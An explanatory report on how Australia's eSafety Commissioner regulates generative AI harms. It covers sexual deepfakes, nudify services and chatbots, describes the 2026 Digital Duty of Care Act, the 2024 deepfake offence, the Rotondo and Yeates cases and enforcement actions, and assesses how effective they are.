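# Australia's eSafety Commissioner and generative AI: sexual deepfakes, nudify services and chatbots

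## The Commissioner's powers and how they reach AI services

Generative AI is software that produces images, video, sound or text on request. It has made it easy for people to create realistic sexual pictures of real people, and for children to have sexual conversations with chatbots. The main regulator responsible for both problems in Australia is eSafety, the office of the eSafety Commissioner, which regulates online safety nationally. Its work on AI concerns sexual deepfakes (realistic sexual images or videos of real people, made or altered with AI or other software), nudify services (apps and websites that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude) and chatbots that expose children to sexual or self-harm material.

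Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, the law behind most of that work, in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. eSafety has therefore had to fit AI products into legal categories meant for websites, messaging apps and search engines. Parliament passed a second law on 25 November 2026 that deals with AI services more directly, but its main part does not start for a year.

### The office and its head

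The office opened in 2015 to cover only children, and Parliament extended its remit to adults two years later. Julie Inman Grant, who was born in America and had worked in policy roles at Microsoft, Twitter and Adobe, has been commissioner since January 2017. Her second five-year term ends in January 2027, well before the main part of the new law begins.

An independent review of the Online Safety Act, which the government published in early 2025, recommended replacing the single commissioner with a commission of several members. The government formally responded on 14 April 2026, according to *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (Australian Government, 2026), an issues paper on the new law. It has so far kept the single commissioner. The *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Australian Government, 2026), an exposure draft that ministers released for comment in September,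 retained the role and gave it more functions. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) describes a law that expands the commissioner's powers.

### Notices, codes and standards

eSafety's oldest tool is the removal notice, an order to take material down, normally within 24 hours. It can go to a platform, the company hosting the material or the person who posted it. Most notices start with a complaint from the victim. Under the 2021 Act, someone facing cyberbullying or adult cyber-abuse had to complain to the platform first and wait 48 hours. A person whose intimate image appears online without consent can go straight to eSafety. That route is also open to victims of sexual deepfakes, because the Act's definition of an intimate image includes altered pictures. Removal notices are limited in scale because each one deals with particular items and leaves the software that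 made them online.

A transparency notice addresses a company's practices instead. The government publishes Basic Online Safety Expectations, which set out what online services should do for their users, and in 2024 it added expectations about generative AI. No court can penalise a company for falling short of them, but eSafety can compel a company to report on how it meets them, and a company that fails to answer properly can be fined. X, formerly Twitter, received an infringement notice for A$610,500 in October 2023 over its answers about child sexual exploitation. The company contested its obligation to answer and lost its appeal in July 2025.

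Binding rules for whole classes of service come from industry codes and standards. Trade associations draft a code, and the commissioner registers it if it offers the community appropriate safeguards. If it doesn't, the commissioner can write a standard instead. Inman Grant did so after rejecting the industry's 2023 drafts for messaging services and for "designated internet services", a broad class that covers most websites and apps that have no category of their own. Her standards took effect in December 2024. The one for designated internet services applies to generative AI services that carry a high risk of producing illegal material, and to platforms that distribute AI models. She also delayed the code for search engines until its drafters had dealt with AI-generated answers, which Microsoft and Google were then adding to search.

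A company can face a penalty sooner for breaking a standard, which eSafety writes, than for breaking a code, which industry writes. Breaking a standard immediately exposes the company to a civil penalty, a fine that a court orders without a criminal conviction. If the company breaks a code, eSafety must first direct it to comply, and it risks the penalty only if it ignores that direction.

The rules also divide by subject. The Unlawful Material Codes and Standards cover material that nobody may lawfully share, such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. The Age-Restricted Material Codes require services to keep pornography, self-harm content and similar material, much of it lawful for adults, from under-18s. They have applied to AI services since March 2026. Industry drafted all the Age-Restricted codes, so a chatbot company that lets children into sexual role-play gets a warning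 stage. The maker of a high-risk image generator does not, because it falls under a standard written by the regulator.

### From a letter to a fine

eSafety usually begins by writing to the company, setting out the suspected breach and asking what it will do. Many cases can end there, since a company may change its product or block Australian users. If it does neither, eSafety can issue a formal warning or, under a code, a direction to comply. It can also accept a binding undertaking or issue an infringement notice, a smaller fine that needs no court hearing. For the large penalties eSafety has to go to court and prove the breach. Where a service has broken the law repeatedly, the commissioner can ask the Federal Court to order it to stop operating in Australia.

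A small nudify operator or chatbot site may have no office or assets in Australia, so an Australian judgment against it may be hard to collect. eSafety can instead act against the search engines and app stores that lead users to it. A link deletion notice requires a search engine to stop linking to material, and an app removal notice requires an app store to stop offering an app. Under the 2021 Act, both notices covered only the most serious class of content. The Australian Government's September draft extended link deletion to intimate images, cyberbullying and adult cyber-abuse if eSafety had already issued a removal notice for the material. It also created separate notices against apps and websites that exist mainly to make fake nudes.

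Before the new law, the fine eSafety cited most often in its warnings was A$49.5 million, the maximum for a company that ignored a direction to comply or broke a standard. Federal statutes set fines in penalty units so that Parliament can raise them all at once. The maximum for these breaches was 30,000 units, which at A$330 a unit is A$9.9 million for an individual, and the law multiplies that by five for a company.

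The A$330 value looks out of date. Federal law indexes the unit to inflation every three years, and a rise was due on 1 July 2026. The government put its proposed maximum under the new law at A$109 million, and the September draft set that maximum at 60,000 units. Dividing A$109 million by 300,000 (60,000 units times five) gives about A$363 a unit. At that value, the older ceiling would be about A$54.5 million for a breach committed now.

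| Breach by a company | Penalty units | At A$330 a unit | At about A$363 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a removal notice, 2021 Act | 500 | A$825,000 | A$0.9 million |
| Ignoring a removal notice, September 2026 draft | 6,000 | A$9.9 million | A$10.9 million |
| Ignoring a direction to comply, or breaking a standard | 30,000 | A$49.5 million | A$54.5 million |
| Breaching the duty of care, September 2026 draft | 60,000 | A$99 million | A$109 million |

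These are ceilings for a single contravention, and a court decides how much of the maximum a breach deserves.

### The duty of care

All of these tools rely on the regulator or the victim to act first. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) records the independent review's finding that the framework had not kept pace with changes online. The government responded with the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act 2026, which requires a service to look for foreseeable risks to its users and reduce them before anyone comes to harm.

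The wording of the central obligation changed as the bill went through Parliament. The Australian Government's September draft required anyone responsible for a service to "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment". Applying that test meant weighing the likelihood and severity of a harm against what the company knew or ought to have known, what it could do about the harm, the cost to the company, and any loss of privacy for users. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), published on the day the bill passed, instead quotes a duty to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment". Courts will have to decide how much a company must do for its action to be "appropriate".

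The draft defined a safe online environment as one that protected everyone from "seriously harmful" material and conduct and protected children from a wider range of harms. The seriously harmful category included child sexual abuse material, grooming, and encouragement of suicide or self-harm. The wider range for children added pornography, the promotion of disordered eating, bullying, and design features such as endless feeds. A chatbot that coaches a teenager in self-harm fits the first category, and one that offers a teenager pornography fits the second. The draft did not name sexual deepfakes of adults, so eSafety would have had to treat them as something else it covered, such as material meant to cause serious harm by harassing someone, or encouragement of a crime.

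The draft made AI services a separate category, defined as any service that lets users generate material with AI and share it through another online service, such as a social network or a website. A chatbot whose conversations are not shared elsewhere might not have met the second condition, but it would probably have been covered anyway as a designated internet service, a broad category that eSafety uses today. The draft also exempted lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults". This exemption might not have covered conversations with an AI companion (a chatbot marketed for friendship, emotional support or romance), because they involve only one adult. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that the minimum safety standards in the law as passed extend to AI chatbots. The Act also restricts chatbots that simulate emotional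 intimacy with children.

The most concrete obligation is the risk assessment. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, confirms that the Act requires one in writing every year. Under the September draft, a provider had to identify each reasonably foreseeable risk, the content and design features behind it, and the people it might affect. It also had to record its countermeasures and explain why it expected them to work. A new assessment was due before any change that could add new risks, so a company planning to add photo editing to its chatbot would first have had to consider whether people would use it to make fake nude images of their classmates. Providers had to keep each assessment for six years and give it to eSafety within 30 days of a request. These records could help the regulator a good deal, because a company's own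 assessment would be evidence that it had foreseen a danger if it then did little about it.

Low-risk services fall outside the law. The communications minister, Anika Wells, gave the websites of a café and a bookkeeper as examples.

### The Greens' price, and the timetable

Ministers published the draft bill on 8 September and closed consultation two weeks later, on 22 September. The House of Representatives passed the bill in October with 23 amendments (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). The government lacks a majority in the Senate, and the conservative Coalition opposed the bill, so Wells made a deal with the Greens on 24 November. The next day the Senate passed the bill 36 to 23, and the House gave final approval 97 to 43.

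The Greens obtained two things in return for their votes: a right for individuals and groups to sue companies that breach the duty, and an external body to handle complaints. *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) describes the right as a clearer path to damages for recognised psychological harm from addictive features or harmful content. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University quoted by So, argued that regulators' fines may not deter the largest companies and that private claims hold them to account more directly. Her argument applies better to big platforms than to small nudify operators, which would be as hard for a victim to sue as for eSafety to fine.

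The deal also raised the maximum penalty, though accounts of the final formula differ. Stan and Information Age give it as A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, while in the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the 5% replaces the A$109 million. The difference hardly matters for the largest companies, because 5% exceeds A$109 million once revenue passes about A$2.2 billion, but a limit of 5% alone would cap the fine for a small AI company with revenue of A$10 million at A$500,000.

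The Act starts in stages. Under the Australian Government's draft, the takedown provisions would begin the day after Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law. These provisions included the notices against fake-nude apps and the wider link deletion powers, and they cut the wait before eSafety can act on bullying and abuse complaints from 48 to 24 hours. The duty of care and the higher penalties for ignoring removal notices would begin 12 months after assent. Stan gives the same one-year delay for the duty in the Act as passed, so it would start in late 2027.

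The existing codes and standards are due to end when the duty of care takes effect. One schedule of the draft would repeal them, and the law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) noted that the new regime would also replace the Basic Online Safety Expectations. The Age-Restricted Material Codes would then have governed AI services for only about 20 months, though they remain binding until the change. Afterwards AI companies will have a general duty, and the draft let eSafety publish guidelines on how to meet it. This gives the regulator more room to deal with future products but leaves companies less certain about what they must build.

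### The dispute over speech

Critics of the Act mainly object that it defines harms vaguely and sets large fines, so companies will delete lawful speech to be safe. The Coalition took this position in September. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* warned of sweeping political power over lawful speech and news, with too much of it resting with the communications minister. On the day of the final vote, the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. David Brat, the US ambassador, had made the argument about vague harms and heavy fines in a post the day before, adding that the burden would fall disproportionately on American companies.

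Critics could point to the September text, which listed as harmful to children any material that "encourages or promotes hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality", without defining hostility. The text also let the minister add further categories after taking eSafety's advice. Wells replied that the provision was not about disagreeing with feminism or expressing an opinion, but aimed to protect children from content promoting hatred of women, violence and harassment. The government also made some concessions, tightening the definition before the final vote, and by November the bill had a category of excluded material.

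eSafety rejected the warning about free speech too, on the ground that internet companies depend on engagement to make money, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*. A company that lives on users' posts does have a reason not to delete them freely. How far that reason holds against a possible fine of 5% of global revenue is uncertain, and the answer will depend on how eSafety and the courts treat honest mistakes.

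A Senate inquiry examined many of the same issues before the vote. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), tabled on 20 November, considered whether the central standard was clear, how harm was defined, and how public-interest, health and religious material would be treated. Sarah Hanson-Young, who negotiated the deal for the Greens, was the committee's deputy chair, and Sarah Henderson, who led the Coalition's criticism of "undefined concepts of harm", was a member. Johnson and Ambrose (2026), writing for a US technology think tank in *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, argued that the enforcement powers threatened encryption and that the right to sue would bring frivolous claims. By contrast, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026)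 said the draft's protections were narrow and left out the risks to elections, media freedom and free expression that European law addresses.

The charge of vagueness is weaker for the AI harms discussed here than for the bill as a whole, because child sexual abuse material, pornography shown to children and encouragement of suicide are far easier to recognise than a hostile attitude. Repeal would remove the duty for these harms too. If the codes lapse in late 2027 and a new government abolishes the duty a year later, Australia would have no binding safety rules written for AI chatbots or image generators unless that government restored the codes or wrote new ones.

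## Criminal and civil penalties for people who share sexual deepfakes

Most of the figures usually cited for sexual deepfakes in Australia cover broader categories of abuse. eSafety estimates that image-based abuse, the sharing of intimate images without consent, affects 11% of Australian adults, but this estimate includes real photographs and predates today's image generators. *eSafety Commissioner* (AdNews, 2026) reports more than 2,000 complaints to the office between July and December 2025, but these concerned sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to release sexual images unless the victim complies. Men aged 18 to 24 were the most affected group. In contrast, 99% of deepfake pornography victims were women in a 2023 study cited in *Chapter 2* of the Parliament of Australia's Senate report on the 2024 deepfake bill.

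Inman Grant told the Senate inquiry that explicit deepfakes online had increased by "as much as 550 per cent year on year since 2019". Growth at that rate would multiply the number more than 10,000 times in five years, so the figure probably describes the total rise over several years. It also covers material on the internet worldwide, not the number of Australian victims.

Sexual deepfakes are reportedly becoming more common in schools, but there is no count of incidents. The Queenslander's October article *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) describes eSafety's submission to a federal parliamentary inquiry into AI. eSafety said it had helped set up a reporting system for schools in response to a growing number of incidents in which teenage boys made and shared sexual deepfakes of girls from publicly available photos. Independent Schools Australia told the Senate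 in 2024 that students were also targeting staff.

### The 2024 offence

Until September 2024, the main federal offence for sharing sexual images covered only "private sexual material", in which the person shown could reasonably expect privacy. Deepfakes were a problem because victims take no part in making them and so may not have a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to the bill's explanatory memorandum, as summarised in *Chapter 1* of the Parliament of Australia's report. Federal prosecutors gave the example of a face pasted onto a publicly available pornographic video.

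The *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024*, in force since 3 September 2024, replaced the privacy test with a consent test. The prosecution must prove that the accused used a phone or internet service (a "carriage service") to transmit material of another person who is or appears to be at least 18. The material must show, or appear to show, that person in a sexual pose or activity, their genitals or anal region, or a woman's breasts. The accused must also have known that the person did not consent to the transmission, or have been reckless about whether they consented.

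"Transmit" includes publishing, advertising and making available, so someone who reposts a stranger's deepfake can commit the offence. Recklessness includes giving no thought to consent. The Act does not define consent. The Attorney-General's Department told the Senate that the word has its ordinary meaning of free and voluntary agreement, but sexual assault services wanted a definition because defence lawyers could otherwise dispute what the word means. Jonathan Clough, a law professor, said that on his reading the prosecution must prove what the accused knew or disregarded about consent, but need not prove that consent was actually missing.

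The offence applies whether the material is unaltered or has been created or altered using technology, and a note in the Act gives deepfakes as an example. The word "realistic" appears only in that note, so a court may have to decide whether a crude edit "appears to depict" its subject. Clough wanted the word in the offence itself, while the Australian Federal Police preferred wording that new technology would not make obsolete.

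There are exceptions for law enforcement, court proceedings, and genuine medical or scientific purposes. A wider exception protects any transmission that a reasonable person would consider acceptable, given the material, the circumstances, the effect on privacy and the relationship between the people involved. The accused must point to some evidence that an exception applies.

The Law Council of Australia, which represents lawyers, objected that the offence could catch innocuous conduct and left too much to police discretion. A parliamentary scrutiny committee asked whether the offence might cover non-sexual nudity, and whether Parliament could have kept the old offence and added a new one for deepfakes alone. The Attorney-General's Department, which supported passing the bill urgently, said in its response that Senator Paul Scarr had also recommended considering a version closer to the old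 law. These objections matter more for real photographs, such as a beach picture with a topless stranger in it, than for deepfakes, because people have few innocent reasons to send a realistic fake nude of someone who hasn't agreed to it.

The maximum sentence is six years in prison. It rises to seven if the sender also created or altered the material, or if courts had already made three or more civil penalty orders against the sender for posting intimate images or ignoring notices about adult cyber-abuse. The Law Council thought these maximums could be disproportionate because comparable state offences carried about three years and recklessness is enough for a conviction. The Australian Human Rights Commission considered them appropriate to the harm.

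The rule about three civil orders had little practical use when Parliament wrote it. Inman Grant told the Senate that, to her knowledge, nobody had offended more than three times, and her office had sought few orders. The committee accepted the threshold but recommended a review after two years.

### Making an image, and images of children

The 2024 Act does not make it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult and keep it. The Attorney-General's Department explained that the federal parliament has limited constitutional power over crime and that the states usually deal with "pure creation". Federal power over communications supports an offence of sending an image, but it is less clear that this power supports an offence of making one on a home computer.

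Several witnesses thought the department was being too cautious. Michael Bradley, who gave evidence in a private capacity, argued that generating an image with AI would require a carriage service. That is true of nudify websites, but a person can also run an open-source model offline. Clough suggested an offence of accessing the material, modelled on child exploitation law. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, and Rüya Tuna Toparlak compared creating a sexual deepfake to voyeurism, which many countries punish even if the victim never finds out and the offender never meant to share anything.

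The committee left the creation of sexual deepfakes to state law and recommended that the states adopt matching offences. Both Houses of the New South Wales Parliament have since passed a bill, introduced in August 2025, that covers production as well as distribution, according to Mondaq's *The Offence of Producing or Distributing Deepfake Porn Without Consent in NSW*. The Queensland offence that police described to the Senate covered only sharing and carried a maximum sentence of three years. Whether someone commits a crime by making a fake nude in private can therefore depend on the state they live in.

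The 2024 Act also excludes images of people who are or appear to be under 18, because federal law already treats them as child abuse material, even when AI produced them. That law is much harsher, with up to 15 years in prison for possession alone. Under New South Wales law, production carries up to 10 years. An adult who makes a fake nude of a 17-year-old and shows it to nobody can face a long sentence, while doing the same to an 18-year-old is not a federal offence. In 2026, the Australian Federal Police announced charges against a man whose seized material allegedly included about 100 AI-generated images with file names indicating child abuse.

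The heavier penalties also apply to schoolboys who make fake nudes of their classmates. Children can be held criminally responsible from the age of 10, but if they are under 14, the prosecution must prove they knew the act was seriously wrong. Independent Schools Australia asked for consequences suited to a child's age, and the Law Council proposed letting police issue cautions instead of prosecuting. In 2024 a deputy commissioner of the federal police told the Senate that the force had never charged anyone younger than 18 under the image-sharing law then in force.

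### The civil route and the Rotondo case

A victim who mainly wants an image removed can complain to eSafety without naming the person who posted it. If eSafety is satisfied that the victim did not consent, it can send the poster a removal notice and direct them to take further steps, such as deleting copies. If the poster does not comply, eSafety can go to the Federal Court, where it has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. The civil law also covers threats to post an image, which the 2024 offence does not. Most cases end well before court. eSafety told the Senate that informal requests worked more than 80% of the time, and it reported in *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* that it had removed over 85% of image-based abuse material in the previous financial year.

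That penalty was the first under the 2021 Act, according to the Commissioner. Anthony Rotondo admitted the facts set out in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025). Between November 2022 and May 2023 he posted 12 sexual deepfakes of six Australians on a website for such material. He found a picture of each person online, uploaded it to a page that generated naked or semi-naked images, and saved the result. One of the women told eSafety that she felt "violated, vulnerable and completely without agency", even though the video of her was clearly fake.

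On 5 May 2023 eSafety emailed him a removal notice and a direction to delete his images of two of the women. He replied that evening that he did not live in Australia and that the notice "means nothing to me". He then posted six more deepfakes, some of them to retaliate against people involved in issuing the notice. He also did not pay two infringement notices of A$3,300 each.

Rotondo seems to have lived in the Philippines, and eSafety sued only after he flew to Brisbane in October 2023. A judge ordered him to take the images down and keep the victims' names confidential, according to the Federal Court's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)* (2023). He emailed the court papers, including the names, to eSafety and 49 other addresses, with more deepfakes attached. Queensland police arrested him the next day on separate charges. From custody he gave eSafety his login details, and its investigators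 removed the images. The court fined him A$25,000 for contempt in December 2023.

In September 2025 Justice Longbottom set the main penalty at A$343,500, made up as follows.

| Breach | Penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Five posts, November and December 2022 | A$15,000 each | A$111,000 each |
| One post, March 2023 | A$18,500 | A$137,500 |
| Six posts after the notice, May 2023 | A$35,000 each | A$137,500 each |
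| Ignoring the removal notice for 175 days | A$20,000 | A$26.3 million |
| Ignoring the direction for 175 days | A$20,000 | A$26.3 million |

He was penalised about twice as much for the posts he made after the notice because the judge found that he had deliberately defied the law. The maximum penalties for ignoring the two orders are so large because each day counts as a separate breach, but the judge treated each 175-day period as one course of conduct.

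eSafety had asked for A$400,000 to A$450,000. Rotondo said he had no money, and the judge accepted that he was not well-resourced and gave weight to a warning that the sum sought might be oppressive. His eventual cooperation also counted strongly in his favour, since the images would probably never have come down without it. The judge rejected his argument that posting on a pornography site was less serious than posting on social media, and also eSafety's argument, so far as it made one, that a first case called for a higher penalty.

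The judgment may also allow prosecutors to use the seven-year offence for repeat offenders, which requires three civil orders. The judge imposed a separate penalty for each of the 12 posts, so Rotondo arguably has more than three orders, although no court has ruled on whether each penalty counts as a separate order.

### The first prosecution

The 2024 Act could not apply to Rotondo's posts because it covers only material sent after it began. The first person prosecuted under it was William Yeates, a law student from Adelaide who was 18 at the time of the offences. He turned a teenager's graduation photo into pornography and spread it through several accounts on X. Arise TV's *First Prosecution Of its Kind As Teen Faces Charges Over AI Deepfake* reports that he faced 20 federal charges, some of which prosecutors withdrew after he pleaded guilty to four. According to Mamamia's *'I was not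 yours to expose.'* (2026), two of those four concerned sexual material that he made or altered without consent from October 2024 to February 2025, and the other two concerned harassing or offensive use of a carriage service.

Yeates's victim told the court in September 2026 that she first saw the photo on a pornographic website and now felt sick whenever she looked at it. Yeates apologised and called his actions repulsive. In October the court sentenced him to two years and three months, but Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026) reports that a release order spared him immediate jail. The judge found "no malicious motive", according to the headline of IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026). The offence does not require malice, so such a finding can affect the sentence but not guilt.

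### Do the penalties deter?

McGlynn, eSafety's expert witness against Rotondo, testified that people may hold back from sharing sexual deepfakes if they know that it is unlawful and that punishment is likely. McGlynn (2025), in *Prof McGlynn’s Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia*, described the outcome as proof that regulators can challenge the seeming inevitability of this abuse. The judge accepted that the penalty had to send a message, but the court had no measurement of whether such messages reduce offending.

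Punishment is hard to make likely when the offender is overseas. Rotondo ignored eSafety for more than five months while he could have removed the images, and two of them stayed online for almost a year. He cooperated only in custody, after choosing to travel to Australia. Had he stayed away, eSafety could still have pursued the website, but it would have had little power to make him comply. The Australian Federal Police Association told the Senate in 2024 that civil proceedings are expensive and that an offender with few assets is "effectively impervious" to them. Prison is a stronger threat to someone with no money. Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) reports that Rotondo later went to jail over fake nudes of women and girls.

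Neither eSafety nor the police can penalise an anonymous offender they cannot identify. Having the platform remove the images still helps the victim, but it does not punish the poster. Some anonymous offenders can be found. Yeates used several accounts and still ended up in court, though he lived in Australia. The law had been in force for only about a month when he began offending, and it did not deter him. People who were deterred do not appear in court records, so the cases of two offenders are not evidence of how many there are. The penalties probably work best on adults in Australia who know the law and expect police to trace them. They probably work less well on teenagers, whom several Senate witnesses described as impulsive or as treating the images as a joke.

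### The My Face, My Rights Bill

Existing law also does little about non-sexual deepfakes. eSafety told the AI inquiry that face swaps, fake dance videos and harmful memes can cause deep distress, but that it may be unable to seek their removal unless they meet the threshold of one of its complaint schemes, such as the one for cyberbullying.

Independent senator David Pocock has proposed the Online Safety and Other Legislation Amendment (My Face, My Rights) Bill, which reached the Senate on 24 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Online safety and other legislation amendment (My face, My rights) Bill 2025*, the bill would require an Australian's express, voluntary and informed consent before anyone shares a realistic image, video or sound recording that falsely depicts their face or voice, whether or not it is sexual. Anyone who knowingly posted such material without consent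 would face a civil penalty. Platforms would have 48 hours after a complaint to remove it, and eSafety could then order its removal within a further 24 hours.

The bill would add little for victims of sexual deepfakes, who can already obtain a removal notice without first waiting for the platform. It would mainly benefit people whose faces or voices appear in other kinds of fakes. Digital Policy Alert lists the bill as under deliberation and records no step after its introduction. The bill cannot pass the House of Representatives without the government's votes.

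## Enforcement against nudify services

Penalties for sharing sexual deepfakes apply only after the images exist. Since September 2025, eSafety has also acted against the services that make them, first under rules against child sexual exploitation material and then under rules that keep children away from pornography. Neither set of rules bans nudify services, and a new power that took effect in December 2026 mainly makes them harder to find.

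### How a nudify service works

According to Henry's *Australia set to ban ‘nudify’ apps. How will it work?* (2025), an AI model analyses the uploaded photograph and produces a realistic picture of the person's face on a naked body, predicting what the clothes cover. The process takes seconds and requires no skill.

The operator of a nudify service needs little technology of its own. It can download an open-source AI model from a model host, a website where developers publish models, and adapt it to produce nudity. Other companies supply the web hosting and the login system. App stores, search engines and advertisements bring in users, and a payment firm collects the money. Henry, a professor at RMIT University who sits on eSafety's expert advisory group, cites a July 2025 study of 85 nudify websites with a combined average of 18.5 million visitors over six months. The sites relied on services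 such as Google's sign-in system and hosting from Amazon and Cloudflare, and 18 of them made between US$2.6 million and US$18.4 million in that time.

A regulator can therefore pressure a nudify service without reaching its operator. Henry notes that Apple and Discord have removed nudify apps and their developers' accounts. Meta bans such apps too, but it ran more than 87,000 advertisements for one called CrushAI before suing the Hong Kong company behind it.

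### The UK-based provider

eSafety's first case began with reports that Australian school students were using two websites to make sexual deepfakes of their classmates. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned the UK-based company that ran them. The company had breached an industry standard, it said, because it lacked safeguards against the creation of child sexual exploitation material. Its own marketing was strong evidence, since it advertised undressing "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option and a "sex mode". The two sites had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. eSafety did not name the company, to avoid promoting it.

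In November the company blocked Australian users. eSafety now referred to three services, which together had about 100,000 visits a month, and did not explain why it had earlier counted two. The case never went to court, so no judge has ruled on what safeguards the standard requires of an image generator.

By May 2026, the services had a new owner and were available to Australians again, with mandatory age checks and other safety measures that eSafety (2026) did not describe.

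### The Argentina-based provider

The Age-Restricted Material Codes gave eSafety a second way to act. An AI service that can produce sexually explicit material must use age assurance (verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age) to keep out under-18s. Soon after the codes began in March 2026, eSafety wrote to the Argentina-based operator of another nudify service, which had nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. The operator did not reply, and in May eSafety directed it to comply within 14 days. This was eSafety's first enforcement action under these codes for systemic non-compliance.

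The operator then closed that service and two linked ones to Australians, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*, published in June. Visitors from Australia can still open the landing pages, but the content is blurred and they cannot log in. The services told eSafety they would stay closed until they had age checks.

The company had ignored a letter but obeyed a formal direction, and it is not clear why. eSafety had threatened a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, which it would have struggled to collect in Argentina. It had also threatened to have search engines delist the site. This may have been the more credible threat, because the operator would have lost users without eSafety needing to collect any money.

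In early June eSafety sent a direction to one more service, which promised to comply within three weeks. It then announced that the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia had all withdrawn or taken measures to comply. Its announcements give this breakdown:

| Services | Rule | eSafety's action | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three first run by the UK-based provider | Industry standard on unlawful material | Formal warning, September 2025 | Open under a new owner, with age checks |
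| Three linked to the Argentina-based provider | Age-Restricted Material Codes | Direction to comply, May 2026 | Closed to Australians |
| One other service | Age-Restricted Material Codes | Direction to comply, early June 2026 | Had promised to comply |

Only three of the seven were closed to Australians when eSafety made the announcement.

### Model hosts, app stores and search engines

eSafety also put pressure on Hugging Face, the best-known host of open AI models. It had found that Australians were downloading models from hosts like this one and using them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children and survivors of abuse. Hugging Face hosted nudify models as well.

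In November 2025, eSafety reported that Hugging Face had changed its terms of service after eSafety raised concerns. Account holders must now take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce these terms when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties if it does not.

The change makes a model's uploader responsible for foreseeable misuse, but its reach is limited. Hugging Face has to act only once it knows of a breach. A person who has already downloaded a model can keep using it offline, whatever the host does later. eSafety's description of the new terms also does not mention sexual deepfakes of adults.

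In June 2026 eSafety said it was examining whether app stores and search engines were meeting their own obligations under the codes when they led users to nudify services. It has not announced a result. Henry suggests that search engines could block words such as "undress" and "nudify", or show a warning to people who search for them. Inman Grant said regulators should also stop these services from making money. eSafety has not announced any action against a payment firm.

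### The gap for adult women

The standard used against the UK-based provider protects children who appear in images, while the codes used against the Argentina-based provider protect children who use the service. A nudify service can comply with both by refusing to make nude images of children and admitting only adults, and still make fake nudes of any woman whose photograph a customer uploads.

Inman Grant has said nudify services have "absolutely no positive use case", yet the rules she was enforcing let them operate once they added safeguards for children. She seemed to acknowledge this in May 2026, when she said the codes required operators "at the very least" to keep children out. An age check would not have stopped Rotondo, who was an adult.

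Age checks address the problem in schools, where both the person making the image and the person in it are usually under 18. In the 18 months before the first warning, eSafety received more reports from under-18s about digitally altered intimate images than in the previous seven years combined. Four in five of these reports involved images that targeted girls or women. If age checks keep teenage boys off the most popular services, they protect many of these girls, but they do little for a woman targeted by an adult, such as a former partner or colleague.

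### What geo-blocking achieves

Services that withdraw from Australia usually do so by geo-blocking, or refusing connections that appear to come from Australian internet addresses. Users can get around this with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country. Henry adds that people can find nudify chatbots inside messaging apps and swap tools through private forums and file-sharing platforms.

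Inman Grant argues that blocking helps by adding "friction". This is a reasonable argument for teenagers who act on impulse, because some of them will give up when the first site they try does not work. It is weaker for an adult who has already decided to make an image and is willing to search for ten minutes to find another way.

The traffic figures suggest that some users may have switched services. When eSafety acted against the Argentina-based provider in May 2026, it said the service's Australian traffic had increased sharply over the previous six months. The UK-based provider had left Australia at about the start of that period. eSafety did not connect the two events, and the service may have grown for other reasons. Even if all of its 40,000 monthly visits came from former users of the blocked sites, that would be less than half of the 100,000 visits those sites lost. The remaining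 users could have moved to smaller services or stopped.

There appears to be no independent measurement that would settle this. All the Australian traffic figures come from eSafety's announcements, which do not explain how it obtained them and switch between "visits" and "visitors", even though one person can make many visits. eSafety has also not published total nudify traffic before and after the withdrawals. Its submission to the AI inquiry still described a growing problem in schools.

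### The new removal notices

The Australian Government announced in September 2025, a week before eSafety's first warning, that it would restrict access to nudify tools. It said that technology companies would be responsible for keeping the tools unavailable, and that it would avoid restricting legitimate, consent-based AI services. It did not yet have a detailed plan. Rintoul's *Deepfake abuse app ban* quoted Wells suggesting that eSafety might block the apps from app stores or websites, or that the government might direct platforms to remove them. DIGI, which represents technology companies, welcomed the proposal and said its members were already acting against such apps.

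The resulting powers came into effect in December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. The Australian Government's September draft shows how the government meant them to work. Under section 86B, the commissioner could act if satisfied on reasonable grounds that an app or website

- "was designed for the predominant purpose of generating fake nude material", or
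- "is being predominantly used to generate fake nude material".

eSafety could then order an app store to remove the app, or order an app store or search engine to remove links to the app or website. It could also order them to remove advertising for it, information about it and access to it. The company had 24 hours to comply, unless the commissioner allowed longer, and had to do only what it was capable of doing.

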